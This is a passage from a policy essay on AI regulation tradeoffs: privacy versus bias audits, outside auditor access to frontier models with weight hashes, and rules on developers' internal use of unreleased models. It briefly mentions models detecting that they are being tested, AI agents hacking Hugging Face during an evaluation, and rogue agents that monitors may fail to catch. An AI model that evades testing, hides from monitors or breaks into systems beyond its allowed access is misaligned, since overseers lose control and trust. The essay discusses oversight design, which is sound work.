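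The interim arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the June rule. If detecting serious attacks required 30 days of data, the company accepted a gap in its defences for some customers from September. It may have judged those customers safe or decided that losing their business would be worse. Ordinary users, who had less bargaining power, kept the old terms.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

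Protecting privacy also conflicts with preventing discrimination, even though both concern present harms. If the law restricts data on ethnicity or applicants don't provide it, an auditor can guess it from names and postcodes, but wrong guesses make bias harder to detect.

Suppose a lender's software rejects 30% of one group and 15% of another, the groups are the same size, and an auditor assigns 20% of each group to the wrong one. The auditor will measure rejection rates of 27% and 18%, a gap of nine percentage points when the real gap is 15. If the real gap were smaller, the measured gap could be too small to distinguish from chance.

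The EU's 2026 decision to let more companies use sensitive data for bias tests is a reasonable tradeoff, because people want to keep their ethnicity private partly to avoid discrimination, which the tests are meant to find. But a database of employees' ethnicity or religion is dangerous if misused, as the Dutch tax authority's use of nationality data showed.

Strict conditions reduce that danger but can also hinder outside audits. Under the original AI Act, a company could not let other parties access the data and had to delete it after correcting the bias. An independent auditor might then have to rely on the company's own calculations. The auditor could instead write the test, have the company run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals for each group, but would still need a way to check that the company had used the right records.

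### Access for auditors

For frontier models, independent scrutiny conflicts with security. An auditor who can only type questions into a chat page will learn how the model answers, but not whether it detects that it is being tested or what its developer removed from an earlier version. Finding out may require access to the model's internal calculations, its training records and a copy without safeguards. Each extra person with that access creates another way for a spy or thief to potentially obtain the weights.

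Auditors can work on the developer's premises and machines, so that the weights never leave. A developer can also prove, without handing over the model, which version the auditor tested. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers file a "hash" with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so a developer could not quietly swap the tested model for another. The auditor would still need ordinary access to learn whether the model was dangerous.

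Security rules also affect who can audit AI systems. If a government admits only a few cleared firms, it excludes the kind of outsider who has often discovered bias. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software from outside the companies and showed that it made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Reserving all AI testing for approved auditors would make such work harder and do little for security, because the researchers never needed the companies' secrets.

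Tiered access can resolve most of the conflict between the two aims by granting broad rights to test public products and narrow rights to examine a frontier model's inner workings. But access alone does not produce useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses this problem now that leading companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. If auditors must keep their findings secret, the public learns only that an audit took place.

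### Models that nobody outside can use

Limits on public release leave developers and governments free to use the same models in private. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the consumer. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) stresses that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in the summer of 2026, before the public had access to the models involved. No rule about who may buy a model would have prevented that. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told *Fortune* that developers had often not applied safeguards to models they used internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating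 AI* (Toh, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

People with very different fears support regulating private use. MacCarthy and Beier call the media coverage of extinction after the summer's incidents a distraction, but they want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI experiments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants rules because he expects AI systems to build ever more capable successors, which he considers the most dangerous thing humanity will ever do. This is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, and it has the predicted weakness, since the two sides propose quite different rules.

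In November, Jacob Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that developers use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Outsiders could then see roughly how capable those models were, and developers would have less reason to race in secret. Using a METR chart, Brinton estimated that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. The gap was 5.4 points when he allowed for the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. A ban on public use can therefore widen the private lead that Brinton wants to close.

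Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a slightly looser version that would require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. The public version could have safeguards, so releasing Fable, the version with safeguards, would allow the developer to use Mythos internally.

The obvious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said staff doubted that the newest internal models could be released safely. Some people at the companies and elsewhere were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Patel replies that if a developer cannot control a model well enough to release it, the model is even less fit to design the next one. Anthropic partly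 agrees. It told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Patel's reply is weaker against the worry that users will misuse the model than against the worry that the model itself will misbehave, where it is strong. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a company's engineers, who don't want to make a pathogen, but dangerous with the public, because a few people do want to make one. Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a user making a weapon could not catch rogue agents inside a data centre either. That may be true, but a company can use identity checks to keep criminals away from an internal model even if its monitors can't catch weapon-makers or rogue agents.

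Brinton's rule could also encourage hasty releases. If a company cannot use its best model for research until the public has it, every extra week of safety work delays that research, and the company may be tempted to launch before the safeguards are ready. Under the rule, Anthropic's November pause on releasing new frontier models would also have stopped the company from using those models in its own research. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might count that as a benefit, but it would have given Anthropic a strong reason not to pause.

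The rule annawang proposed avoids this problem by requiring a wait but not a release. A developer could not use a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after filing the model's hash with the auditor. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90. This would give testers time without exposing the public to the model, but the public would learn much less about what the company had built. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a hash identifies a model but does not record how staff use it.

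Both rules apply to developers, so an intelligence agency could still use a model that its maker has withheld from everyone else. Leicht fears that the agency could use it to exploit software flaws, but it could also use it to sift through private messages. That would be an ordinary violation of privacy and, on a large enough scale, a step towards the concentration of power that some forecasters fear. Requiring agencies to record such uses and show the records to an independent inspector would serve both aims, although the inspector would need access to some of the government's most closely held secrets.
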